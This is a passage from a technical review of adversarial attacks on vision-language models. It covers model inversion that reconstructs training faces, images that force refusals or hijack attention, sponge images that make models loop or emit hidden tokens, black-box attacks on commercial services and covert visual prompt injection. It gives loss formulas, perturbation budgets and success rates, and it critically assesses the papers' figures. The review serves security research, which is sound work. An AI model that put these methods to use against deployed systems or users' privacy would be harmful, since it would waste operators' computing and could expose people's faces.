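Model inversion is an attack on the training data. The attacker starts with text, such as a person's name, and searches for an image that makes the model respond with that text. If the model learned the name from photos of that person, the image may resemble them. The image itself is what the attacker wants, so the attacker doesn't need to send it to anyone or keep it within a perturbation budget.

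Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, adapted this method to VLMs. Adjusting pixels directly tends to be slow and ineffective, so they used an image generator trained on public photos of faces. The generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and the attack adjusts those numbers:

1. Generate 2,000 random faces and keep the 16 that best fit the target name.
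2. Give each face to the VLM, ask who the person is, and compute a loss for each token of the name.
3. Adjust the generator's numbers to reduce the combined loss, and repeat this 70 times.
4. Test slightly altered copies of the 16 results and keep the eight faces that still fit best.

Once the model has written the first part of a name, it may predict the rest from the text alone, so the later tokens reveal little about the face. The team's best method therefore weights each token in proportion to the model's attention to the image when predicting it. Most of the improvement, however, came from combining the tokens. In tests on LLaVA-v1.6, with Gemini 2.0 Flash comparing the reconstructions with real photos, success rose from 44% when the attack adjusted the face after each token to 59% when it averaged all of them. Weighting raised it only to 61%.

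The most convincing test used photos of 1,000 people from CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset that has no names. Nguyen and colleagues gave each person a random made-up name before fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.6 on the photos, so the model could have learned which face belonged to which name only from this training. A separate face classifier matched the reconstructed faces to the right person out of 1,000 in 45% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This is close to a secret-swap test, since a different random assignment of names should produce different faces. The result is strong evidence that the weights leaked information about the training photos.

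The paper's headline figure of 61.21%, also for CelebA, comes from human raters, who each saw a reconstructed face next to four real photos and said whether they showed the same person. For four models fine-tuned on another face dataset, FaceScrub, the rates were 53 to 57%.

These ratings are harder to interpret than the classifier's results. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often raters would accept a reconstruction of the wrong person, so it is unclear how lenient the raters were. The ratings are also similar for models that differ widely on other measures. On FaceScrub, people accepted 54% of the faces from Qwen2.5-VL and 57% of those from LLaVA-v1.6, while the classifier recognised 13% and 38%. There were as many raters as reconstructed images, at eight per person, which suggests that each image received only one rating.

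The study also shows that the model's own answer is poor evidence of disclosure. With the two methods that combined all the tokens, over 95% of the final images made the model give the target name, but far fewer looked like the right person. The images that produced the name without resembling the person worked like ordinary adversarial images and did not reveal the face.

The attack requires the model's weights, internal attention values and output scores, as well as the target's name and a generator for the right kind of image. It produces an approximate likeness, and the attacker cannot tell from it which details are accurate. Besides attacking models they had fine-tuned, Nguyen and colleagues reconstructed celebrities' faces from the public versions of LLaVA-v1.6 and MiniGPT-v2, but they give only example pictures for these, with no success rate. The risk from public models to people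 who appear in only a few training photos remains unmeasured.

### Forced refusals

A forced refusal needs neither private data nor a way to send it to the attacker, so VMA's results are more informative here. Wang and colleagues took 161 image-question pairs that the models normally answered from MM-Vet, a general test for VLMs. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial images made DeepSeek-VL refuse in 88.20% of cases, LLaVA in 93.79%, Qwen2-VL in 94.41% and Phi-3 in 96.89%. At 8/255, the rates ranged from 94.41% to 100%. GPT-4o again judged the answers, but this time its instructions matched the attacker's goal, since it only had to decide whether each answer explicitly refused.

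In the published examples, all four models begin with the same apology and then give different reasons for refusing. In one, the picture shows a worksheet of simple sums, and the user asks for the answer to 9 + 3. Phi-3 writes that answering equations goes against responsible AI practices, while Qwen2-VL writes that the equation is not visible. The attacker apparently forced only the first few words, and each model generated the rest.

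In 2024, before VMA, Shao and colleagues forced refusals from LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each image, they picked one of ten refusal sentences at random as the target, so that the adversarial images would not all produce the same wording.

They also varied what the attacker knew about the user's question. In the easiest case, the attacker knew the exact question. In the second, the attacker knew roughly what the user would ask and trained the image on rewordings. In the third, the attacker knew nothing and used questions that a language model had written to suit any picture. On a standard set of questions about photos, LLaVA-1.5 refused more than 88% of the time in all three cases. Models that the attack did not target almost never refused, which is what the attacking company in their scenario would want.

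### Making one image work for many questions

VMA optimises each image for one question, and the image often stops working when the user asks something else. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this weakness with 100 harmless pairs of images and questions. After building an adversarial image for each pair, they asked the original question, five rewordings of it and five unrelated questions borrowed from other pictures. The target was one of five fixed replies, ranging from a single word to a sentence of 17 words, and the output had to match it exactly. They then compared VMA with Attention Hijacking, their own attack, at a budget of 16/255:

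| Model | Attack | Original question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VMA | 0.988 | 0.512 | 0.086 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.674 |
| InternVL-2.5 | VMA | 0.944 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VMA | 0.856 | 0.150 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 0.880 | 0.790 | 0.662 |

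These are averages over all five replies, only two of which are outright refusals. The last column matters most for a third party who posts an image and cannot know what people will ask about it, and VMA almost always fails there. Plain projected gradient descent did worse than VMA on the original question but better on unrelated questions, where its success rates were 0.238, 0.035 and 0.016 on the same three models. VMA's stronger optimiser may fit the image too closely to the one question it was given.

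The team looked for the cause in the model's attention. When a VLM predicts a token, many units called attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the prediction. During a successful attack, some heads gradually shifted their weight from the question to the image. When the question was changed, the attack still worked if this shift persisted, but the model answered normally if the new question drew the attention back.

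Attention Hijacking adds a term to the loss that rewards this shift directly. For a given head and a given token of the target reply, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, 1.5 − average attention per image token / average attention per question token)²

The penalty is 0.49 at a ratio of 0.8 and falls to zero at 1.5, after which the search can focus on the wording of the reply. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because an image usually has many more tokens than a question. With 256 image tokens and 16 question tokens, a ratio of 1.5 means that the image as a whole receives 24 times as much attention as the question. The attack applies the penalty to a random 40% of the heads and trains each image on the original question and two rewordings.

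Wang, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which mattered, using a refusal as the target and InternVL-2.5 as the model. The complete attack succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions. It still reached 96% without the two rewordings, but only 14% without the attention penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty causes the improvement. It is less clear why the penalty works. A different penalty, which pushed the model to ignore the question entirely and spread its attention evenly over the image, reached only 20%, so making the image dominate is not enough by itself and the form of the penalty also matters.

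Training an image on many questions was already known to make it work on new ones. The fixed-sentence image that Bailey and colleagues trained on 52,000 requests worked on all 1,000 new ones at 32/255, and on 94% at 4/255. Attention Hijacking gets similar results on its best model from three questions and 300 steps, so its main advantage may be that it takes the attacker less effort. Giving VMA extra questions raised its success on unrelated ones only from 0 to 4%, but that test used only a few questions, and the team did not compare its method with training on thousands.

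Attention Hijacking also works when the changes to the image are harder to see. It made InternVL-2.5 refuse 73.6% of unrelated questions with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and 92.8% with a limit of 8/255. An attacker with the weights can therefore make the model refuse most questions about an image that looks normal.

The attack works poorly or not at all on models whose weights the attacker did not use. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried images built on InternVL-2.5 on three other models, their own attack and all the others transferred poorly. Bailey and colleagues found that none of their fixed-sentence images worked when moved between LLaVA and an older model, BLIP-2. They then trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, which it had not been trained on. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about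 5 to between 3 and 4 during training, which they took as a sign that an image trained on more models might transfer.

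## White-box experiments on images that prolong the answer

An attacker who wants to waste computing time has more freedom than one who wants a refusal, because any long answer will do. The first such attacks on VLMs mainly made the end-of-sequence (EOS) token less probable. Later attacks make the model repeat itself, hide the extra tokens from the user, or search directly for inputs that produce long answers.

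### Delaying the EOS token

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, developed the attack that most later papers use for comparison. Their attack, Verbose Images, combines three losses. The first is the average probability of the EOS token over the N tokens of the current answer:

EOS loss = (P₁(EOS) + P₂(EOS) + … + P_N(EOS)) / N

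They argue that lowering this average is not enough, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the model still writes "A dog on a beach", the caption is complete and there is little to add. The other two losses therefore disturb the text itself.

The uncertainty loss measures how far the probabilities at each step are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Reducing this loss makes every token less predictable. It also tends to make the EOS token less likely, since that token would have a probability of only 0.002% in a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens.

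The token diversity loss acts on the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token before making its prediction. The attack stacks these vectors into a matrix and increases its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which tends to be large when the vectors point in many directions.

The team ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with a budget of 8/255 and an output cap of 512 tokens. They tested 1,000 photos from each of two standard collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet. The results for MS-COCO were:

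| Model | Clean length (tokens) | Attacked length (tokens) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 318.7 | 31.8 times |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 times |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 140.4 | 2.2 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 321.4 | 7.1 times |

The paper's headline figure for these photos, 7.87 times, is the average answer length under attack across all four models divided by the average length for clean images. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 8.56. Results for individual models range from about 2 to over 30 times, so neither figure describes a typical model. Running time and energy use also grew. On BLIP-2, both rose about 20-fold, from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds and from 16 to 322 joules. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

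On BLIP-2, the EOS loss alone produced 119 tokens and the uncertainty loss alone produced 140, so directly suppressing the EOS token was not the most effective part of the attack. All three losses together produced 227 tokens. With a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255, the answers still averaged 92 tokens, ten times the length of answers to clean images.

A user would probably notice that something was wrong, because the share of objects BLIP mentioned that were not in the photo rose from 11% to 80%. Later in 2024, *Verbose Samples* extended the attack to video, replacing the token diversity loss with one that makes features vary more between frames.

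Wang and colleagues used VMA, the attack they had also used to force refusals, to try to delay the end-of-sequence (EOS) token until the model had written at least 10,000 tokens. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, more than 70% of attempts reached that length. Average running time rose more than 200-fold on DeepSeek-VL and more than 400-fold on the other three models. Increases this large are possible only if the answers to unmodified images are very short, here a few dozen tokens at most.

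### Making the model repeat itself

An attacker can hardly make a model output a chosen text of thousands of tokens. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present RECITE, an attack that instead forces a short repetitive text and lets the model continue it.

The target begins with the model's own answer to the clean image, up to the first punctuation mark. One version of the attack then adds five more copies of the last word. If the clean answer began "A dog on a beach," the target would be "A dog on a beach beach beach beach beach beach". Another version repeats the whole phrase. The image only has to make this short target probable, and the model then keeps repeating without further help. As the repetition continued, the next repeated token became steadily more probable, and its lead over the second most probable token grew.

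Text can also trigger the loop without an adversarial image. When the team typed the repetitive target after the user's question, with ten copies of the last word, 50 to 100% of the answers became endless, depending on the model. The weakness therefore seems to lie in the language model, and an adversarial image can trigger it without changing the question.

The team tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They first limited answers to 500 tokens and counted an image as successful if the answer reached that limit. Repeating the last word succeeded for 78 to 100% of images, while repeating the phrase succeeded for only 16 to 72%. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, at least 93% of the successful last-word images still produced answers that reached it.

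With the last-word version, the attacked answers averaged 2,021 to 2,048 tokens, 10 to 59 times as long as the clean ones. These averages must exclude the images on which the attack failed. On the larger LLaVA, 22% of the images produced answers shorter than 500 tokens, so the average over all images could not exceed about 1,700, yet the paper reports 2,021.

The smallest Qwen model took 88 seconds instead of 2.8, and the smaller LLaVA 96 seconds instead of 1.75. InstructBLIP's time rose only sixfold, from 191 to 1,155 seconds, although its answers were about 52 times as long. An ordinary answer of 39 tokens should not take three minutes, so something other than decoding was probably slowing this model down.

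Building an image took 15 to 61 seconds, while a comparable attack on text took about 100 to 200 times as long. When 40 participants saw a RECITE image, a noisy image and a compressed image, they chose the RECITE image as the most suspicious only 6.88% of the time.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, produce repetition without choosing any words in advance. They noticed that the EOS token is much more probable after punctuation than after, say, an adjective. Using 10,000 photos, they measured its average probability after each part of speech, and they built these averages into the loss:

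loss = average of w × P(EOS) + λ × average size of the hidden states

The weight w is larger after the kinds of word that often end an answer, so the search concentrates on places where the model is most likely to stop. The second term is based on the observation that hidden states are smaller and less varied when the model is stuck in a loop, so penalising their size pushes the model towards repetition. Verbose Images does nearly the opposite by rewarding varied hidden states.

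Fu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, 300 steps, a cap of 1,024 tokens and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Answers to the altered MS-COCO photos averaged 1,020 tokens on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) and 1,002 on InstructBLIP, compared with 67 and 86 for the clean photos. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen2.5-VL, where answers averaged 798 tokens, and on InternVL3, where they averaged 554. If each image either filled the cap or left the answer unchanged, these averages would mean that the attack worked on about three quarters of the images for the larger Qwen and half for InternVL3.

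The team also varied the cap, using 100 photos and the smaller Qwen model, whose clean answers averaged 68 tokens:

| Output cap | Verbose Images (tokens) | LingoLoop (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 179 | 256 |
| 512 | 252 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 328 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 635 | 2,048 |

LingoLoop's answers reached the length limit at every setting, so its amplification factor rose from 3.8 to 30 only because the limit was raised. The paper's highest figure, 367 times, comes from a test with a much higher limit. If the clean answer in that test was of average length, the prolonged answer was about 25,000 tokens long.

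Suppressing the EOS token produced most of the effect. With equal weights for all parts of speech and no penalty on hidden states, answers already averaged 844 tokens. The grammatical weights raised the average to 927 and the penalty raised it to 964. Momentum, which smooths the search by carrying over earlier steps, brought it to the cap of 1,024. With the penalty alone, answers averaged only 562 tokens.

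### Hiding the extra tokens

A user who sees the same word 2,000 times will suspect an attack or at least close the window. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) avoids this by making the model repeat a special token, such as the marker for the beginning of a text. Chat software normally removes these tokens before displaying the answer, so the user sees an ordinary reply and a long delay, which could pass for a slow connection.

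The attack trains the image to make the model first write the same reply it gives to the clean image and then repeat the special token. Each of these two parts has its own loss, and a third loss lowers the EOS token's score throughout the answer. The image has to work for questions the attacker cannot foresee, so the team had a language model write many different questions about each picture. They collected the target model's normal replies and trained the image on all these pairs.

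| Model | Clean length (tokens) | Attacked length (tokens) | Visible part (tokens) | Growth in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80 | 1,543 | 160 | 18.1 times |
| MiMo-VL | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 5.7 times |
| Gemma 3 | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 7.0 times |

The visible replies stayed fairly good. Their average quality score was 4.75 on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 4.72 for clean images, and it fell by about 0.4 on the other two models. By contrast, Verbose Images reduced the score on Gemma 3 from 4.09 to 1.59. The attack was not fully hidden from users, since the visible part was still 1.4 to 2 times as long as a normal reply. The operator can also detect the extra output, because its software can count every token.

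A later test found a much weaker effect. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran Hidden Tail on Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of 8/255 and a cap of 512 tokens. The running time rose from 4.6 to 6.5 seconds, a factor of 1.4 instead of 18. The cap explains only part of the difference, since it still allows an answer about six times as long as a clean one of 80 tokens. Ni and colleagues say Hidden Tail was designed for different conditions from their low-perturbation test, so the smaller pixel changes may be another reason. They also picked tokens at random, which gives the model more chances to leave the loop.

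### Searching for the longest answer

Delaying the EOS token is an indirect way to get a long answer. An attacker can't optimise the length itself with gradients, because it is a whole number that changes in jumps. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) solve this in *An Image is Worth Ten Thousand Words* by splitting the attack into two stages.

The first stage leaves out the image and searches for a text that makes the language model write as much as possible. GPT-2 XL, a small language model, proposes texts and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the number of tokens in the answer. Reinforcement learning needs only this count, so the length does not have to change smoothly.

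The second stage makes the image imitate the text. The attacker takes a short piece of the winning text and repeats it until there is one text token for each visual token. Projected gradient descent then adjusts the pixels so that each visual token's vector points in the same direction as its partner's:

loss = −(average similarity) + 0.8 × (standard deviation of the similarities)

The standard deviation is there to stop the search from matching a few tokens almost perfectly and neglecting the rest.

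The attack needs the weights of the vision encoder and projector, and its second stage also uses the vectors for the text tokens. Luo and colleagues are almost right that it doesn't need the language model's weights, but the table that holds these vectors is normally part of the language model. Still, the attacker never has to compute gradients through the language model, which is by far the largest part of most VLMs.

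With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 5,000 steps and greedy decoding, all 100 test images produced answers that reached the 1,024-token cap on BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and 99 did so on InstructBLIP. The paper reports answers 121.90 times as long as the clean ones for BLIP-2, 87.19 times for InstructBLIP, 9.44 times for LLaVA and 6.48 times for Qwen2-VL. These ratios differ because the clean answers differed in length, averaging 8.4 tokens on BLIP-2 and 158 on Qwen2-VL. The attacked answers were practically the same length on all four models, so the ratios don't show which model is more vulnerable.

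### Changing the question as well

Ni and colleagues let the attacker write the question too. Their method, Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization (JPPO), repeats these steps 200 times:

1. Adjust the pixels to reduce three losses. One is the probability of the EOS token, another is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the image and the question, and the third keeps the hidden states easy to compress.
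2. Let the model answer, and measure the time and energy.
3. Take phrases from the answer that contain new words and add them to the question, which may grow to 200 words.

The attacker keeps the image-question pair that used the most energy. The attacker computes gradients only for the input and so never has to trace them through a long answer.

The team tested five models with a budget of 8/255 and a cap of 512 tokens. The paper's headline results are for ImageNet photos, where the running time rose by a factor of 4.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 4.5 to 21.2 seconds) and 36.6 on BLIP-2 (from 0.55 to 20.2 seconds). The increases on MS-COCO were larger. The attacked requests took about the same time on both models, but BLIP-2's factor is eight times as high because it normally writes a caption of about eight words, whereas Qwen2.5-VL writes about 80.

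Altering both the image and the question increased the estimated energy more than altering either alone. On Qwen2.5-VL, altering the image multiplied it by 3.9, altering the question by 3.4, and altering both by 5.8. The pattern was the same on the other four models. At most 1.9% of the long answers on any model were loops, so JPPO must prolong answers differently from RECITE and LingoLoop.

To check whether any long question would be enough, Ni and colleagues wrote a neutral one of the same maximum length. It raised the running time by at most 2.4 times, while JPPO raised it by at least 4.1 times. But the neutral question asks for a plain, restrained description and tells the model that nothing specific is required. Ni and colleagues did not test a question that simply asks for a very long answer. An attacker who can write the question could use that method without altering the image, so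 JPPO's advantage over this obvious alternative is unknown.

The paper also compares JPPO with LingoLoop, using greedy decoding for both. On Qwen2.5-VL, both came so close to the 512-token cap that the test could not show which was more effective. On InstructBLIP, LingoLoop produced 495 tokens and JPPO 393, even though LingoLoop changed only the image.

Building one JPPO pair took an average of 582 seconds on BLIP-2 and 7,495 seconds, about two hours, on LLaVA-NeXT. Each use then added about 20 seconds to the victim's computing time. The attacker would therefore have to submit the pair about 30 times on BLIP-2, and 360 times on LLaVA-NeXT, before the victim lost as much computing time as the attacker had spent. A RECITE image takes far less time to build. If the same hardware builds the image and runs the model, a single use can take more of the victim's computing time than the attacker spent.

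An attacker can also reduce the computation per input by reusing one alteration on many inputs. VidDoS, published in March 2026, uses a single patch that works on many videos. This would matter most for live video, where an attacker has no time to run a new search for every clip.

### Why results for Verbose Images differ

*ChronoPatch* compares its own black-box attack with Verbose Images, which had much weaker results than in its original paper. On MS-COCO photos, Verbose Images lengthened answers by 4% on BLIP-Large, 58% on LLaVA, 60% on InternVL3 and 84% on Qwen3-VL. In the original paper, the increases on MS-COCO ranged from 120% to over 3,000%.

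One reason is how much of the image the attacker could change. *ChronoPatch* limited every attack to 5% of the image, while Gao, Bai and colleagues altered all of it. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the 5% limit leaves the attacker about 7,500 values to adjust instead of 150,000. Similarly, Bailey and colleagues' email attack rarely worked when confined to a patch covering 7% of the image.

The clean answers were also longer in *ChronoPatch*, so the same attacked length amounts to a smaller percentage increase. On InternVL3, Verbose Images raised the average length from 76 tokens to 362 in Fu and colleagues' test, where the attack could use the whole image. That is an increase of 375%. In *ChronoPatch*, the average rose from about 244 tokens to 389, or 60%. On Qwen3-VL, the clean answers averaged almost 400 tokens and the cap was 1,024, so no attack could have increased the length by more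 than about 160%.

The small editable area is the most likely cause of the 4% on BLIP-Large, although *ChronoPatch* also used a larger version of BLIP than the original paper and greedy decoding instead of random sampling. Long clean answers cannot explain the result, because the clean captions had about 22 tokens and the cap was 512, which left room for a 23-fold increase.

Results differ widely even when the attack can alter the whole image. Four teams tested Verbose Images on InstructBLIP with MS-COCO photos and a budget of 8/255:

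| Team | Steps | Output cap | Choice of tokens | Clean length | Attacked length | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Bai and colleagues | 1,000 | 512 | Random | 64 | 140 | 2.2 times |
| Ni and colleagues | 1,000 | 512 | Random | 50 words | 130 words | 2.6 times |
| Fu and colleagues | 300 | 1,024 | Greedy | 86 | 332 | 3.9 times |
| Luo and colleagues | 5,000 | 1,024 | Greedy | 12 | 1,004 | 86 times |

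The first two teams used nearly the same settings and got similar results. Both also found a growth of about 25 times on BLIP-2. Another team has therefore reproduced the original result under similar conditions.

Luo and colleagues ran the search for five times as many steps as the original, doubled the cap and used a prompt that produced very short clean answers, all of which favour a high factor. Fu and colleagues ran only 300 steps, which may have been too few for an attack that balances three losses. That would help explain why Verbose Images produced only 328 tokens on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, while suppressing the EOS token alone produced 844, even though Verbose Images includes a similar loss.

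Decoding settings also affect answer length. When Fu and colleagues prohibited any repeated pair of tokens, answers to Verbose Images reached the 1,024-token cap, and answers to clean images became three times as long. Because so many things affect length, a larger increase in one paper does not show that its attack is stronger than another paper's. Comparing attacks requires the same model, prompt, cap and decoding settings, and enough steps for each search to finish.

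### Sampling, output caps and reasoning

Every open model targeted in the white-box experiments wrote at least four times as much as usual under one or more of the attacks. The weakness is therefore common, at least among models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The cost to a real service would depend on settings that these experiments mostly simplified.

Greedy decoding makes the attack easier. The answer ends only when the EOS token is the most probable one, so if EOS had a probability of 0.4 at every step and another token always had 0.6, the answer would never end. If the software instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the same answer would end after 2.5 steps on average. For an even chance of exceeding 1,000 tokens under sampling, the attacker would have to keep the EOS token's probability below about 0.0007 per step.

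Many services use nucleus sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to make up a fixed share of the total probability, such as 90%, and picks one of them at random. If the EOS token is outside this group, the answer can't end at that step. With a 90% share, a repeated token with a probability above 0.9 is the only one left to pick, so a strong loop continues. This fits RECITE's finding that the repeated token becomes more and more dominant.

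Verbose Images and JPPO both worked with nucleus sampling, so the attacks don't require greedy decoding. In Ni and colleagues' results, JPPO's answers on Qwen2.5-VL averaged 441 words with sampling and 456 with greedy decoding. On InstructBLIP, they averaged 251 and 319.

Most of these experiments capped output at between 512 and 2,048 tokens. If a service allowed much longer answers, an attack that traps the model in a loop would do more harm than one that only delays the end of the answer, because a loop can continue to the limit. When Fu and colleagues raised the cap eightfold, LingoLoop's answers became eight times as long, while those of Verbose Images became only 3.5 times as long.

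The evidence has a bigger gap for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because none of these papers measures the reasoning separately from the answer. These models' normal outputs are already long, so the amplification factor would probably be lower. If a model usually writes 3,000 tokens and the cap is 16,000, an attack can multiply the length by at most 5.3. But it could add up to 13,000 tokens to the output, far more than most of the attacks above. An attacker might also try to delay the point at which the model stops reasoning and begins its answer. The answer itself could still look normal, and if the service hides the reasoning, the user would see only a delay.

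## Black-box experiments, including tests on commercial services

An attacker without a model's weights cannot compute the gradient, which shows how to change every pixel value at once. A 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single step of the search.

Researchers have tried three ways to attack a model without direct access to its gradients. The attacker can build the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. If the service returns token probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If it returns only the finished answer, the attacker can try many images and keep those that come closest to the goal.

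### Sponge images built on another model

Sponge images that change only the pixels have transferred poorly between models. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested Verbose Images on four open models. With white-box access, the attack made answers to MS-COCO photos 20 to 125% longer. Images built on one model and tried on another made answers anywhere from 7% shorter to 8% longer. The white-box searches ran for only 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original Verbose Images paper, so these results may understate the attack's effect.

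Ni and colleagues got much better transfer with JPPO, which changes the question as well as the image. They built each image-question pair on one of five open models and submitted it unchanged to the other four. In all 40 combinations of source model, target model and photo collection, the attacked requests took longer than clean ones, with slowdowns of 1.79 to 13.38 times. The average was 4.12 times, which preserves about half the gain from pairs built on the target itself. The question may explain much of this success, because the same wording can work across models, while the effect of small pixel changes depends on a model's weights. The transfer tests used the pair as a whole, so they do not show how much the image contributed.

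The effect nearly disappeared on commercial services. In June 2026, the team sent 500 of these pairs to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 500 to the largest Qwen2.5-VL, which has 72 billion parameters, and repeated each request three times. The median attacked answer was 1.07 times as long as the clean one on Gemini and 1.12 times as long on Qwen. The attacked answer was more than 1.2 times as long in 18.8% of cases on Gemini and 24.2% on Qwen. Gemini samples tokens at random by default, so some answers would be that much longer by chance, but only a comparison between repeated clean requests could show how many.

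### Estimating gradients from scores

VLMInferSlow is also the name of an attack that Wang, Yao and colleagues developed for services that return token probabilities. At each step, it makes five random noise patterns. It adds each pattern to the image, then subtracts it instead, and compares the scores of the two versions:

estimated gradient = average of [pattern × (score when added − score when subtracted)] / (2 × noise strength)

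The search then adjusts the image in the direction of the estimate. Each step takes ten queries, and the search runs for 500 steps, so one image requires about 5,000 queries.

The score combines the length of the answer, the probability of the EOS token and the unpredictability of the other tokens. The method can include length, which has no gradient, because it only compares scores.

Across seven open models, the attack made answers to MS-COCO photos 47 to 128% longer. The largest increase in length, 128.47%, was on a version of Flamingo whose language model had only 125 million parameters. The paper's headline claim uses this figure as the maximum increase in computing cost, but running time on that model rose by 105.56% and energy use by 115.19%.

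Some of the gains on other models may come from disturbing the image in any way. On GIT, a captioning model, the attack lengthened answers to ImageNet photos by 94%, while random noise lengthened them by 43%. But the noise changed the images more than the attack did, so weaker noise might have had less effect. On Flamingo, noise made the answers slightly shorter.

The attack needs the probability of the EOS token at every position, as well as the 100 most probable tokens. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that most commercial providers return this data, but they tested only open models, which they treated as closed. A service that returns only text, or only the top few probabilities, would block this form of the attack. But when the team dropped both terms that use probabilities and kept only the one for length, Flamingo's answers still became 64% longer.

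### Searching with only the finished answer

*ChronoPatch* uses only the length of the model's answer. Its first stage resembles the genetic algorithm in *Sponge Examples*. It places small random patches over at most 5% of the image and measures the length of the answer to each version. It keeps the 32 best of 100 versions, recombines and mutates them, and stops when an answer reaches the output cap. The second stage makes the patches fainter as long as the answer stays above 1.3 or 2 times the length for the unmodified image, depending on the model.

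The team tested four open models with greedy decoding. The results for MS-COCO were:

| Model | Clean length (tokens) | Attacked length (tokens) | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 22.7 | 29.9 | 47.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 127 | 185 | 47.08% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 | 938 | 142.42% |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,022 | 293.34% |

Without access to the model's internals, the search found images that made InternVL3 repeat itself in loops. The share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 8% to 66%, and answers nearly reached the 1,024-token cap. On LLaVA, that share rose only from 0.4% to 3%, and answers stayed far below the cap.

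The paper's summary gives the range for running time as 47.86% to 293.34%, which leaves out LLaVA's slightly lower figure. The BLIP-Large result is also doubtful, because the paper lists a 47.92% increase in length, but a rise from 22.7 to 29.9 tokens is only 32%. The increase in running time is larger than 32% and may be wrong too.

It is also unclear how visible the patches were when they produced these answers. The average of 938.13 tokens for Qwen3-VL appears twice in the paper, once as the final result and once as the result of the first stage alone. The longer answers may therefore have come from the patches before the second stage made them fainter.

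Larger models were harder to attack. The team compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL and counted an attack as successful when the answer reached the cap:

| Parameters | Average queries to reach the cap | Success within 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 312 | 92.32% |
| 4 billion | 461 | 82.41% |
| 8 billion | 794 | 68.59% |
| 32 billion | 1,093 | 35.60% |

Size slowed the attack but did not stop it. With enough queries, answers from the largest model still became 110% longer.

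Searching for one image for the 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 320,000 output tokens (794 queries at about 400 tokens per answer). The finished image adds about 535 tokens each time the victim's model processes it, so the model would have to process it about 600 times before the extra tokens equalled those used in the search.

### Longer answers from commercial services

The *ChronoPatch* team also attacked three commercial models, with at most 500 queries for each service:

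| Model | Increase in answer length | Waiting time compared with clean requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 times |

The paper does not say how many images these figures are based on. If the 500 queries covered all the images for a service, there may have been only a few, since a single image took 794 queries on average for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

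To control for some of the normal variation, the team sent clean and attacked requests in random order, with the same prompt and settings, so a busy period on the server should affect both equally. But the team doesn't report the spread of its measurements or the number of repeats, and it gives no results for random patches on these services.

Repeated requests matter here because the search picks the image with the longest answer. If the length of a model's answers to one photo has a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the longest of 500 answers would typically be about 60% longer than average, even if no image had any effect. Enough new requests with the chosen image would remove this bias.

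The waiting times are even less certain because they also include network and queueing delays. Claude had the smallest increase in length but the largest in waiting time. Even if the increases in length are accurate, they are modest compared with the fourfold range in energy that Zhan and colleagues found among ordinary photos.

On Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the direct search lengthened answers by 42%, while JPPO's transferred pairs had a median increase of 7%. This is consistent with feedback from the target model helping the attack, although the two teams used different images and measurements. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, and the results for Qwen3-VL are too narrow to predict how those models would respond.

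### Hidden text that transfers to commercial models

Making a commercial model write a chosen sentence is harder than making it write more. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that prints the attacker's sentence across the middle of an image, too faintly for most people to notice. The attack then uses three open image encoders to adjust the pixels, to bring the image's vector close to those of the sentence and of a second picture showing the sentence in white on black. It keeps adjusting this second picture during the search. All changes stay within a budget of 16/255.

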